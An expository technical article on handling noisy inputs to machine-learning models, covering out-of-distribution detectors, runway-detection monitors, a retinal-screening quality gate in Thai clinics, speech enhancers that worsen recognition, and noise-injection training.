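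The detector can react only to changes that survive in the features. The lists (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8) in the second step, so if haze weakened every feature in the same proportion, the distance would not change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that such methods test whether the features are unusual, which is not always the same as whether the input is unusual. It adds that the best distance measure depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, which the designer doesn't know.

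A detector that uses the model's own features acts inside the model, because most of the network has to run first. Dario and colleagues would not class it with the input checks, because an alarm could mean either that the input is odd or that the model has misread a normal one. A separate network could supply the features so that the check happens before the model runs, but then both networks would have to run.

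### Why unusual inputs and errors differ

A model can classify an unusual input correctly and still make errors on ordinary ones. Suppose a perfect detector receives 10,000 original CIFAR-10 photographs and 10,000 brightened by a factor of 2, and refuses all the brightened ones and none of the originals. At the accuracies above, it prevents 1,960 errors but also discards 8,040 correct predictions, and it lets through all 630 errors on the originals.

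Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on two networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. They knew where each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. Its easiest task was to refuse objects outside the model's categories, which the model cannot classify correctly. Even there, it caught a median of less than 93 percent of the model's errors, because the rest occurred on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were familiar ones altered by, for example, blur or a change in brightness, the detector caught a smaller share of the errors and also refused many images that the model had classified correctly.

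Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether the task was to find unusual images or to find errors. A published score for spotting unusual inputs is therefore weak evidence that a gate will prevent errors. They recommend scoring detectors directly on the model's errors, which is easy when labelled test data exist. They also suggest fitting the detector only to training examples that the model classifies correctly. For one simple detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, while average precision stayed at 68 percent.

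### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues tested both kinds of input check, and a check on the model itself, on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

Their operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the ranges for a normal approach. The training-distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme for the training images. To set the limits, Dario and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a beta distribution) to each property and cut off its extremes, with 1 percent as an example cutoff.

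Unlike a quality gate, the model-scope monitor runs after the model. It stores the range of internal values that accompanied correct detections in training and refuses any detection whose values fall outside that range. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a variant that checks whether the internal features the model relies on are present. This variant is meant to catch images that look valid and produce a confident answer even though those features are absent.

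The measures come from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). In the simplified form used for the runway images, safety gain is the share of all images that the model gets wrong and the monitor refuses. Residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor refuses. The last column below gives the selective risk calculated from these figures.

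| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Training distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors refused 41 percent of all images and 48 percent of the images the model got wrong. Dario and colleagues take the 48 percent as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but refusing 41 percent of images at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. This is why the error rate on accepted images fell so little. The training-distribution monitor did hardly better than chance on these images. The model was wrong on 21 percent of the images that monitor refused and on 20 percent overall.

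That monitor also refused 19 percent of the test images, although its limits exclude at most 8 percent of the training images, those in the top or bottom 1 percent on any of four properties. The likely reason is that 22 runways are too few to represent the other 79.

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images with brightness, fog, Gaussian noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels. The operating-conditions monitor could not detect these corruptions because the position data stayed the same. Under the lightest Gaussian noise, the training-distribution monitor refused 99.8 percent of images, although the model was right on 68 percent. Under medium frosted blur, the model's error rate rose to 38.6 percent, but the monitor refused only 19 percent of images, about as many as without any corruption. Its four measurements responded strongly to noise and hardly at all to this blur,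 regardless of how much either affected the model's accuracy.

A check in front of the model can still be worthwhile, as the results under the heaviest Gaussian noise show. The model was wrong on 81.6 percent of those images. The training-distribution monitor refused all of them, while the model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7 percent of the images. Dario and colleagues suggest that monitors tied to the model are more sensitive to whatever disturbs it, so it makes sense to remove obviously corrupted images first.

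They consider heavy refusal of corrupted images acceptable because such corruption is fairly rare in practice. Its rarity doesn't justify the 15 percent loss of availability on ordinary images, and they conclude that availability with these monitors remains too low for safety-critical use. They tested only a deliberately simple gate, a small model and synthetic images, and they counted an image as wrong if the predicted box overlapped the true one by less than 70 percent. More elaborate gates may do better.

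### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

The best-known field study of a quality gate is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using Google's software to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Previously, nurses had sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for a result. The software could in principle give one in under ten minutes, and it was more than 90 percent accurate in the laboratory.

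The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to refuse images below a quality threshold. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The model refused more than a fifth of the images, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, notes that blur and dark areas might hide the anatomy needed for a definite result.

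A refusal initially meant an automatic referral to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a refused photograph showed a healthy eye, and some lost time trying to retake or edit it. Uploading each image over a slow connection took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. A quality check on the camera itself would have let nurses retake a poor photograph without waiting for the upload.

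The researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed images the system refused as ungradable, together with the patient's records. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. It also gave work back to the specialists, and Thailand had about 200 of them for 4.5 million people with diabetes.

Later reports suggest that refusal rates vary widely with local conditions. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the rate in a Thai multisite study at 8 to 39 percent of images. The Hospitalist reports that 42.5 percent of retinal photographs were ungradable in primary care, where medical assistants took them, and 14.5 percent in specialty clinics with a trained photographer. Training staff may therefore reduce refusals more than adjusting the gate would, although the patients also differed. More-than-mild retinopathy was diagnosed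 in 13 percent of patients in primary care and 24 percent in the specialty clinics.

Published referral rates do not always separate refused images from findings of disease. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial within Thailand's national screening programme in which 31.5 percent of 7,651 patients received a referral. That figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show how many were due to image quality.

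### When a gate works

An input filter works when it can detect poor quality without access to the right answer. It can detect missing pixels and clipped audio this way, but only some of the errors from hurried typing. A spelling check will flag "metfromin" but not a dose of 50 mg where the doctor meant 15 mg.

A new input also has to be easy to get. Retaking a photograph takes seconds if the warning appears while the patient is still at the camera, but may cost the patient a day's wages if it arrives after they have gone home. For a landing aircraft, the next image arrives almost immediately, so a single refusal matters little, though fog can last for the whole approach.

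Refusing an input must then lead to something safer than using the model's answer. A pilot with other working instruments can fly without the camera, and a specialist can examine a patient whose photograph was too dark. But if the patient never sees the specialist, they get no diagnosis instead of a doubtful one. Before tightening a limit, an operator should compare the model's error rate on the additional inputs that would be refused with what happens to people after a refusal.

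## Cleaning the input before the model sees it

Unlike a quality gate, a denoiser lets the model run on a noisy input, so nobody has to retake a photograph or repeat a sentence. But the denoiser's estimate of the clean input contains errors, which can harm the prediction more than the noise would have. This happened in several recent tests on speech recognisers.

### Averages, medians and the Wiener gain

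The simplest denoiser replaces each reading with the average of the readings around it. Suppose a thermometer reads 20.1, 19.8, 35.0, 20.2 and 19.9 degrees, where 35.0 is a glitch. The average is 23.0, about three degrees higher than it would be without the glitch. A median filter sorts the five readings and takes the middle one, 20.1, which the glitch hardly affects.

Averaging works well against small random errors in every reading, and the median works well against rare large ones, such as pixels corrupted by bit errors. The median also keeps sudden changes sharp, whereas an average turns a step into a ramp. But a median over five readings deletes any real event that lasts only one or two readings, such as a narrow peak in a heart trace.

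A Wiener filter takes advantage of the fact that signal and noise often differ in frequency. It splits the input into frequency bands and multiplies each band by a gain

G = S / (S + N)

where S is the power of the signal in that band and N is the power of the noise. This gain gives the lowest mean squared error of any fixed multiplier. The slope of 0.8, which was best for a signal with variance 1 and noise with variance 0.25, is a Wiener gain.

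Suppose a speech recording has two bands with equal noise:

| Band | Speech power | Noise power | Gain | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| High | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

The filter reduces the total squared error from 2.0 to 1.1 and raises the overall SNR from 6.7 to 9.3 dB. The SNR within each band doesn't change, because the gain scales speech and noise equally. The overall SNR improves only because the filter turns down the band where noise dominates.

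The filter also weakens the speech in that band. The gain multiplies amplitude, so power is multiplied by the square of the gain, and only 4 percent of the high-band speech power remains. Consonants such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy at high frequencies. A filter that minimizes squared error can therefore almost remove sounds that distinguish one word from another.

In practice, the filter also has to estimate the noise power, often from pauses in the speech. Spectral subtraction, a related method, subtracts this estimate from the power in each band. When the noise fluctuates around the estimate, isolated peaks remain and sound like brief random tones, known as musical noise. Chondhekar and colleagues note that engineers developed these methods for human listeners and for older recognisers, which were trained mainly on clean speech and benefited substantially from them.

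### Learned enhancers

A learned enhancer uses a neural network to choose the gains. MetricGAN+, a widely used enhancer for speech, works in four steps:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping slices and measure the strength of each frequency in each slice. The resulting grid is a spectrogram.
2. Feed the grid to the network, which outputs a mask, one gain for every cell. The gain should be high where speech dominates and low where noise dominates.
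3. Multiply each cell by its gain.
4. Convert the grid back into sound, reusing the phase of the noisy recording, which describes how the waves line up in time.

The network, unlike a fixed filter, can change its gains from moment to moment, so it can turn down a slamming door without affecting the rest of the sentence. Developers usually train such networks on clean speech mixed with recorded noise, because they then know what the output should be.

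What the network learns depends on how developers score its output. Some score it by the difference between the enhanced and the clean waveform. MetricGAN+ trains the network to raise PESQ and STOI, two automatic scores that estimate how good speech sounds to people and how intelligible it is. Neither kind of score measures whether a recogniser will identify the right words. A listener may prefer a recording in which a faint consonant has disappeared along with the hiss, particularly if the rest of the sentence makes the word obvious.

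### Worse transcripts from cleaner audio

Chondhekar and colleagues tested MetricGAN+ on 500 recordings of mock medical consultations performed by employees of EkaCare, an Indian company that makes a medical scribe. They added continuous hospital sounds, short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, and Gaussian noise, each at three levels. Four recognisers then transcribed the original and noisy recordings, with and without enhancement.

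Enhancement raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points, with a median increase of 3.3 points. Even on the original recordings, with no added noise, it raised the error rate by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

Error rates rose most with Gaussian noise. At its highest level, the noise alone raised the error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, by 9.7 points, and enhancement added another 34.9. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, enhancement raised the error rate from 11.2 to 57.8 percent. With continuous hospital noise at 10 dB, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8 to 25.8 percent.

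The researchers tested only one enhancer and added all the noise artificially, so the recordings lack the echoes of a real ward. One of the four recognisers, Parrotlet-a, is EkaCare's own, and it had the lowest error rate throughout. That is a reason to be cautious about the ranking of the recognisers. There is less reason to doubt the result on enhancement, because enhancement made Parrotlet-a worse too.

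Huo, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition*, compared six enhancers on 1,648 noisy recordings of English sentences read aloud. All six improved all three measures of signal quality, but only MossFormerGAN reduced the word error rate of the speech recognizer Whisper, from 6.54 to 6.05 percent. MetricGAN+ had the second-best score on PESQ, a measure of speech quality, but raised the error rate to 10.59 percent. Unfamiliar speech is unlikely to explain the increase, because its developers had trained MetricGAN+ on recordings from the same collection, though Huo and colleagues had made half of the test recordings noisier than the originals.

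They then varied an enhancer's strength by multiplying each cell by A^α instead of the mask's gain A, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the recording is unchanged, and at α = 1 the enhancer's full gain applies. The reduction in decibels is proportional to α. For example, a gain of 0.2 reduces a cell by 14 dB at full strength, but at α = 0.25 the gain becomes 0.67, which reduces the cell by only 3.5 dB.

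The table gives WER in percent. The reverberant recordings are a separate set with simulated echoes and real background noise.

| Recogniser | Enhancer and recordings | Strength 0 | Best strength | WER at best | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | FRCRN | 17.13 | 0.85 | 10.20 | 10.42 |
| wav2vec 2.0, robust version | FRCRN | 17.20 | 0.60 | 11.39 | 11.60 |
| Whisper | FRCRN | 6.44 | 0.25 | 5.57 | 6.46 |
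| Whisper | MossFormerGAN | 6.50 | 0.30 | 5.27 | 5.69 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | FRCRN, reverberant | 56.52 | 0.70 | 51.61 | 51.71 |
| Whisper | FRCRN, reverberant | 24.02 | 0.10 | 23.97 | 25.80 |

With the same enhancer and recordings, wav2vec 2.0 did best near full strength, while Whisper did best at quarter strength and lost all of the improvement at full strength. FRCRN can also correct the phase, but this didn't consistently help, so the table covers only the strength of the gains.

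Huo and colleagues chose the best enhancement strengths using the same recordings on which they reported their results, which makes the gains look slightly larger than an operator should expect. They also calculated that choosing the best strength for each recording in hindsight would cut Whisper's error rate from 5.57 to 3.74 percent. Some of that fall is luck, since picking the lowest of many results takes advantage of chance variation, but it suggests that recordings differ in how much enhancement they need.

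The two studies suggest that denoising can make speech recognition worse, depending on the enhancer and the recogniser. MetricGAN+ makes Whisper worse on both mock consultations and read sentences, so the EkaCare result for that pair is not specific to its recordings. The MossFormerGAN results show that this does not happen with every enhancer. Since the effect also varies by recogniser, testing an enhancer with one recogniser cannot settle whether to use it with another.

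Chondhekar and colleagues suggest that modern recognisers no longer need enhancement because they learned from noisy audio. Whisper, for example, was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. The wav2vec 2.0 results complicate this explanation, because the version trained for robustness gained almost as much from enhancement as the standard one. However, the robust version was no better than the standard one on the unfiltered recordings, so its training may not have prepared it for this kind of noise.

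*When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (Islam, Nahar and Hamid, 2026) provides weaker evidence about a newer kind of enhancer. SAM-Audio separates whatever sound a text prompt describes, in this case speech. It brought English recordings closer to the clean originals on average, but it raised the error rate of all five versions of Whisper. The base version's error rate rose from 10.5 to 21.7 percent.

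But the largest version of Whisper had an error rate of 119 percent on the same recordings before any enhancement. A large model should not do so much worse than a small one, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The comparisons with plausible error rates before enhancement agree with the EkaCare study, but there are few of them.

### Leftover noise and artefacts

An enhancer can leave some noise in, or it can add artefacts, which are sounds that were in neither the speech nor the noise. In *How bad are artifacts?*, Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022) used an existing method to separate these two errors and test which harms a recogniser more.

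Suppose a recording has only three numbers. The speech is (1, 0, 0) and the noise is (0, 1, 0), so the microphone records their sum, (1, 1, 0). An enhancer returns (0.9, 0.2, 0.3). The 0.9 is speech and the 0.2 is leftover noise. The 0.3 is an artefact, because no mixture of this speech and this noise has a nonzero third number. For real recordings, the method divides the enhancer's output in the same way, but with much longer lists and an allowance for short delays.

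Iwamoto and colleagues applied it to 5,000 simulated recordings in which speech and noise were equally strong. Enhancement did not improve the transcripts. Because they had made the recordings themselves, they could increase or reduce each kind of error and rerun the recogniser. Reducing the artefacts greatly lowered the error rate, while changing the leftover noise had much less effect.

Their explanation is that the recogniser had learned from noisy speech, so leftover noise resembled its training data. Artefacts, by contrast, vary widely and seldom occur in natural recordings. This recogniser was much smaller and older in design than Whisper. Repeating the experiment on real recordings requires knowing the clean speech. The explanation fits the later Whisper results but does not prove what caused them.

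Several microphones work better than one, partly because the extra microphones supply new information and partly because their signals can be combined with few artefacts. A beamformer delays and weights the signals from different microphones and adds them up, which makes speech from one direction stronger. Because the output is a sum of recorded signals, it contains little that the microphones did not pick up. According to Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, beamformers have become the standard first step for recognising noisy speech, but cost and design often limit a device to one microphone.

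For those devices, Ochiai and colleagues propose a training score that penalises artefacts more heavily than leftover noise. The resulting enhancer leaves more noise in the recording, but the recogniser makes fewer mistakes, so a developer who judged the two enhancers by ear might well choose the one that leads to more recognition mistakes.

### Mixing the noisy recording back in

An operator who cannot retrain the enhancer can reduce artefacts by adding some of the noisy recording to the enhanced one. Engineers call this observation adding:

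mixed input = w × x̃ + (1 − w) × g(x̃)

Here x̃ is the noisy recording, g(x̃) is the enhanced one and w is a weight between 0 and 1. In the example with three numbers, w = 0.5 gives (0.95, 0.6, 0.15). The artefact has halved, because the noisy recording contains none, but the leftover noise has tripled. The ratio of speech plus leftover noise to artefact has risen from 9.8 to 17.5 dB, while the ratio of speech to leftover noise has fallen from 13.1 to 4.0 dB. This is worthwhile if artefacts harm recognition much more than noise does.

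Iwamoto and colleagues prove that adding the noisy recording to the enhanced one always reduces the relative level of artefacts if the two are positively correlated, as they are for almost any reasonable enhancer. On real recordings, the technique lowered WER by about 20 percent in relative terms. The benefit was similar when the amount added, w, ranged from roughly 0.23 to 0.44.

Mixing also limits how much the enhancer can delete. If the mask reduces a cell to 1 percent of its original amplitude, mixing with w = 0.5 brings it back to about half, whereas a strength of α = 0.5 brings it back to only 10 percent. If the enhancer tends to remove faint consonants, mixing is probably the safer way to weaken it.

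*Reducing the Gap Between Pretrained Speech Enhancement and Recognition Models* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Whisper on CHiME-4, a standard collection of real and simulated noisy speech. The largest version of Whisper had a WER of 4.66 percent on the noisy recordings and 6.19 percent after enhancement with FRCRN. Mixing the two in a fixed proportion gave 4.51 percent, and using a small extra network to choose w for each recording gave 4.25 percent.

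A fixed weight can also increase errors. With a smaller version of Whisper, the mixture that had worked best on the validation recordings gave a WER of 9.88 percent on the test recordings, compared with 8.78 percent for the noisy audio. In another test, on simulated noise, no mixture was better than the noisy recording alone. WER was 7.51 percent with only the noisy recording, 8.54 percent with equal parts and 12.07 percent with only the enhanced one.

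The network that chooses w does not need the recogniser's help. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends*, trained one to predict the weight from how much the enhancer had changed a recording's energy and spectrum. They used it with a very small enhancer of under one million parameters, on real noisy recordings:

| Input to Whisper Large | WER |
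|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 6.69% |
| Enhanced recording | 6.60% |
| Fixed mixture, w = 0.2 | 6.42% |
| Mixture with predicted w | 6.24% |

This enhancer helped slightly even without mixing. It helped the smallest version of Whisper far more, reducing WER from 35.03 to 26.07 percent with the predicted mixture. A phone or hearing aid that can run only a small recogniser may therefore gain more from enhancement than a server running a large one. But the predicted weight depends on the whole recording, so this version of the method does not suit live captions.

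### When the recogniser cannot change

Developers could avoid much of the mismatch by training the enhancer and the recogniser together, but this requires access to both. Ochiai and colleagues point out that a recogniser may already be in use, and that maintaining a separate recogniser for every enhancer is expensive. An independent filter is often the only option for an operator who rents a recogniser over the internet. The filter's developer can also update it without changing the rest of the system.

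A filter may suit one recogniser and not another. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same enhancer, TF-GridNet, in front of two recognisers. One took detailed numerical features of the sound as input, and the other took tokens, which are labels from a list of 1,000 typical speech sounds. On real recordings, enhancement raised the first recogniser's word error rate from 6.8 to 8.2 percent and lowered the second's from 13.5 to 12.4 percent.

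They got much better results by training a network to convert noisy speech directly into the tokens that the clean speech would have produced, without first making a cleaned recording. This reduced the token recogniser's WER from 13.5 to 6.5 percent and made no difference on clean speech. The WER of a second recogniser that reads the same tokens fell from 17.3 to 8.2 percent, so the filter also worked with a recogniser that was not used to train it.

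Such a filter can focus on the information used for recognition and doesn't have to produce a pleasant waveform. But it is large, with about 312 million trainable parameters, and works only with recognisers that take these particular tokens as input, whereas most commercial services accept only audio.

Even a measure based on tokens can be misleading. Another of their filters, which corrected noisy tokens directly, came closer to the clean tokens than TF-GridNet did but led to more word errors in most tests. The only dependable way to test a filter is therefore to run the recogniser and count its errors.

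Huo and colleagues recommend doing this on a small set of labelled recordings to choose the strength, and repeating the test whenever the recogniser, the enhancer or the setting changes. The recordings need to resemble those in actual use, because an enhancer that reduces errors on one set can increase them on another. In Ashihara and colleagues' test with detailed features, TF-GridNet reduced WER from 6.0 to 3.8 percent on the real development recordings but increased it on the real evaluation recordings.

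The test should also include clean recordings, since the enhancer will process those too. It should use the same devices as the clinic or office. If a device's operating system suppresses noise, the "unfiltered" recording has already been through one enhancer.

### Restored images and invented detail

Blur shows the limits of cleaning especially clearly, because reversing it also amplifies noise. Suppose lens blur reduces the contrast of fine stripes from 1 to 0.01, and the sensor adds noise of 0.02. Multiplying by 100 restores the stripes but also raises the noise to 2, twice their contrast. A restoration method must therefore either leave the stripes out or fill them in based on what it learned from other images.

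The training score largely determines whether a restored image stays blurred or gains sharp detail that may be wrong. If a pixel on a blurred number plate is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a network trained to minimise squared error will output the average, a grey value of 0.5, and the restored plate will still look blurred. A network trained to produce realistic images will output black or white, because real number plates are not grey, but it will be wrong half the time.

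The invented digit looks as sharp as a real one, so neither a person nor a classifier can distinguish the two. But a generative restorer can produce several versions of the image from different random starting points. If the digit changes between versions, the photograph did not determine it, though a digit that stays the same may still come from a bias the restorer learned from its training data.

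Minimising pixel error is also unsafe, because it can erase real but rare features. Suppose 1 percent of scans contain a bright spot of intensity 1 at a given place, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. When the scanner reads 1 there, the probability of a real spot is only about 7 percent, because spots are so rare. The estimate with the lowest squared error is then 0.07, so the spot practically disappears. That is a reasonable estimate of the pixel but a poor basis for a diagnosis, since missing a tumour does far more harm than re-examining a healthy patient.

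Learned restoration methods trained for one kind of noise also generalise poorly to others, as van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) note in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*. Denoising helped the image classifiers that Turgeman and Tirer tested, but the noise level was the same in training and testing. A denoiser that does well in the developer's laboratory may therefore do badly with a different camera.

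They address this by training the restorer against the worst noise within a chosen range, while keeping the scenes the same. They show that this amounts to penalising a restorer whose output changes sharply when its input changes a little. In the simplest, linear case, the restorer learns to leave out detail that it cannot recover reliably, such as the fine stripes above. In their tests on blurred images and medical scans, a restorer trained this way was more robust than one trained on ordinary squared error. They evaluated only the restored images, so the tests do not show whether a classifier would make fewer mistakes with them.

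### Correcting typed text

A basic spelling checker compares each word with a dictionary. If the word is missing, the checker lists the dictionary words that are one or two letter changes away and picks the most common. It cannot detect an error that produces another valid word. For example, it would accept "hart rate", because "hart" is a word for a deer. A checker that uses the context can correct this, since "heart rate" is a far more common phrase. Language models do this well, but they can also rewrite text that was correct.

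Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Robustness of Prompting*. They scrambled or replaced letters within the words of questions, so that "times" might become "tmies", and had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer them. In one version, a language model first repaired each question, following an instruction based on examples of damaged and original questions. The table shows accuracy on three sets of arithmetic problems.

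| Question | AQUA | GSM8K | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 75.7% | 95.7% |
| With typing errors | 57.9% | 69.1% | 89.2% |
| Repaired in a separate step | 61.0% | 73.8% | 94.7% |
| Repaired and answered in one step | 53.2% | 69.1% | 83.7% |

Repairing the input in a separate step recovered most of the loss on GSM8K and SingleEq but only about a fifth of it on AQUA. Asking the model to repair and answer in one step did not help on any of the three datasets and worsened results on two. GPT-4o produced both the errors and the repair instruction, so the examples in the instruction closely matched the errors in the test, whereas real typing errors are less predictable.

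A dictionary checker had mixed results. It raised accuracy from 87.0 to 92.1 percent on one set of arithmetic problems and from 56.9 to 61.6 percent on general-knowledge questions, but lowered it from 89.2 to 86.4 percent on SingleEq. Mu and colleagues attribute such losses to the checker replacing important words with unrelated ones from the dictionary. In a clinic, it could do the same to drug names missing from the dictionary.

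Stronger models need less correction. When letters were scrambled, GPT-4o answered one fewer of the 254 AQUA questions correctly and o3-mini two fewer. Both models have since been superseded. Replacing letters with similar-looking symbols, an error more typical of faulty text scanning than of hurried typing, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more, from 79.5 to 71.7 percent. The full method, which also adds an optimised instruction for answering, raised it to 75.2 percent.

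That method used 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens per question as asking directly. On questions with scrambled letters, o3-mini answered one fewer correctly with this method than without any repair.

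## Making the model itself robust to noise

Developers can also train the model on noisy inputs, so that it tolerates noise without a filter in front of it. The simplest way is noise injection:

1. Take a training example, an input x with its correct answer y.
2. Add random noise ε to the input and leave the answer unchanged.
3. Run the model on x + ε and measure how far its prediction is from y.
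4. Adjust the model's weights slightly to reduce that error.
5. Draw new noise the next time the same example comes up.

The noise must be new each time because a large network could memorise a fixed noisy copy. It must also leave the object recognisable, or step 4 teaches the model to guess.

In *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks*, Shekar, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues (2018) used a variant at Bosch to judge the health of a car's fuel system from 149 sensor readings and values calculated from them. For each training example, they replaced a new random selection of the readings with random numbers. If they had replaced the same readings every time, the network would have learned to ignore those sensors.

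A network trained with 80 readings replaced by noise was right in 88 percent of test cases when 40 readings were noise. Shekar and colleagues also trained networks with some readings set to zero to simulate failed sensors. The best of these was right about 85 percent of the time with 100 readings set to zero. The network trained on undamaged data fell to about 50 percent with 140 set to zero, barely better than always guessing the most common health state, which made up 47 percent of the data.

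Training on random readings also protected against dead sensors, but training on zeros worked less well against wrong readings. This is plausible because random replacement can produce zero, which was the average of each reading after rescaling. The test noise came from the same formula as the training noise, so these results are close to a best case.

### Why noise injection makes a model less sensitive

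Suppose the model is linear, so its prediction is w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. With noise, the prediction becomes w·x + w·ε, and the squared error is

(w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·ε) + (w·ε)²

Now average over the noise, which is independent in each input with mean 0 and variance σ². The middle term disappears because the noise averages zero. The last term becomes σ² times the sum of the squared weights, written ‖w‖²:

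average error = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

Noise injection therefore has the same effect as training on clean inputs with a ridge (or Tikhonov) penalty on large weights. The slope of 0.8 in the earlier example came from this penalty.

The penalty also encourages a model to use several sensors. If two thermometers agree on clean data, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions, but the penalty is σ² for the first pair and σ²/2 for the second, so the trained model will average the two thermometers. Bosch's earlier models all relied on much the same few sensors and failed when one of those sensors failed.

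For a model that is not linear, the slope takes the place of the weights. With one input, a second-order Taylor approximation gives

average error ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²[f′(x)² + (f(x) − y)f″(x)]

The f′(x)² term penalises a steep function. The term with the second derivative f″ can be negative without limit, so minimising this formula directly could produce a useless model. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for training purposes the penalty reduces to a form with first derivatives only. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) gives the intuition that once the model fits its training data, f(x) − y is close to zero and the second-derivative term vanishes.

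The approximation holds for weak noise. If f(x) = x², x = 1 and y = 1, the exact increase in squared error is 4σ² + 3σ⁴, while the formula gives 4σ². At σ = 0.1 the two are practically equal (0.0403 and 0.04). At σ = 1 they are 7 and 4, so the slope penalty doesn't fully describe the effect of heavy noise.

The link is closer for some simple networks. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) studied networks whose first layer stays random while training adjusts only the output layer. For these networks, injecting Gaussian noise becomes equivalent to a weighted ridge penalty as the number of noisy copies grows without limit. Developers can also add noise inside the network. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives the penalty for noise in every layer except the last and finds that the penalty's dominant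 part is always positive.

Bishop proposed minimising the penalised error directly as a practical alternative to adding noise. One advantage is that the penalty is easier to tune, as *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) explains for a reservoir computer, a network in which training sets only the output weights. Changing the noise level requires running all the noisy training data through the network again, while changing the penalty only requires rescaling an existing matrix. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) combines noise with a slope penalty and reports smoother outputs for little extra computation.

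### Matching the training noise to the real noise

Independent noise in every input is easy to generate, but real noise often affects several inputs together. Suppose one microphone records speech plus hum and a second records only the hum, where speech and hum each have variance 1. The ideal weights are (1, −1), which cancel the hum completely.

A model trained on clean recordings, where the second microphone is silent, learns the weights (1, 0), and its squared error on real recordings is 1. If the developer adds independent noise with variance 1 to both microphones during training, the model learns (0.5, 0) and the error drops to 0.5. Training with the real hum would reduce the error to 0. With the artificial noise, the model cannot learn that the second microphone is useful. The noise also acts as a penalty on squared weights, which discourages the weights that would work best.

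A developer who doesn't know what noise to expect can mix several kinds in training. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tested this on six versions of small language models that write programs. They fine-tuned each model (trained the finished model further) on about 30,000 programming tasks. In some versions of this training, they altered the wording of the tasks by adding typing errors, substituting synonyms, changing tenses, and translating the text into another language and back. The table shows how often the programs passed their tests, averaged over the six models.

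| Fine-tuning | Clean prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| On clean tasks | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| On altered tasks | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Nearly all the improvement on altered prompts came from fine-tuning itself. Using altered tasks for fine-tuning added only 0.5 percentage points on altered prompts and lost 1.0 on clean ones, so on these averages it helps overall only if at least about two thirds of the prompts are noisy. The effect also varied a lot between models. On altered prompts, CodeLlama-7B gained 3.9 points from the altered tasks and DeepSeek-Coder lost 2.8.

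Liu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because they emphasise relative degradation, the share of the clean score that a model loses on altered prompts, which fell from 12.8 to 8.2 percent. But this measure can also improve when the clean score gets worse. Training StarCoderBase-1B on altered tasks reduced its relative degradation from 16.0 to 12.4 percent, but the model also produced fewer working programs, as its score fell from 21.3 to 20.2 percent on clean prompts and from 17.9 to 17.7 percent on altered ones.

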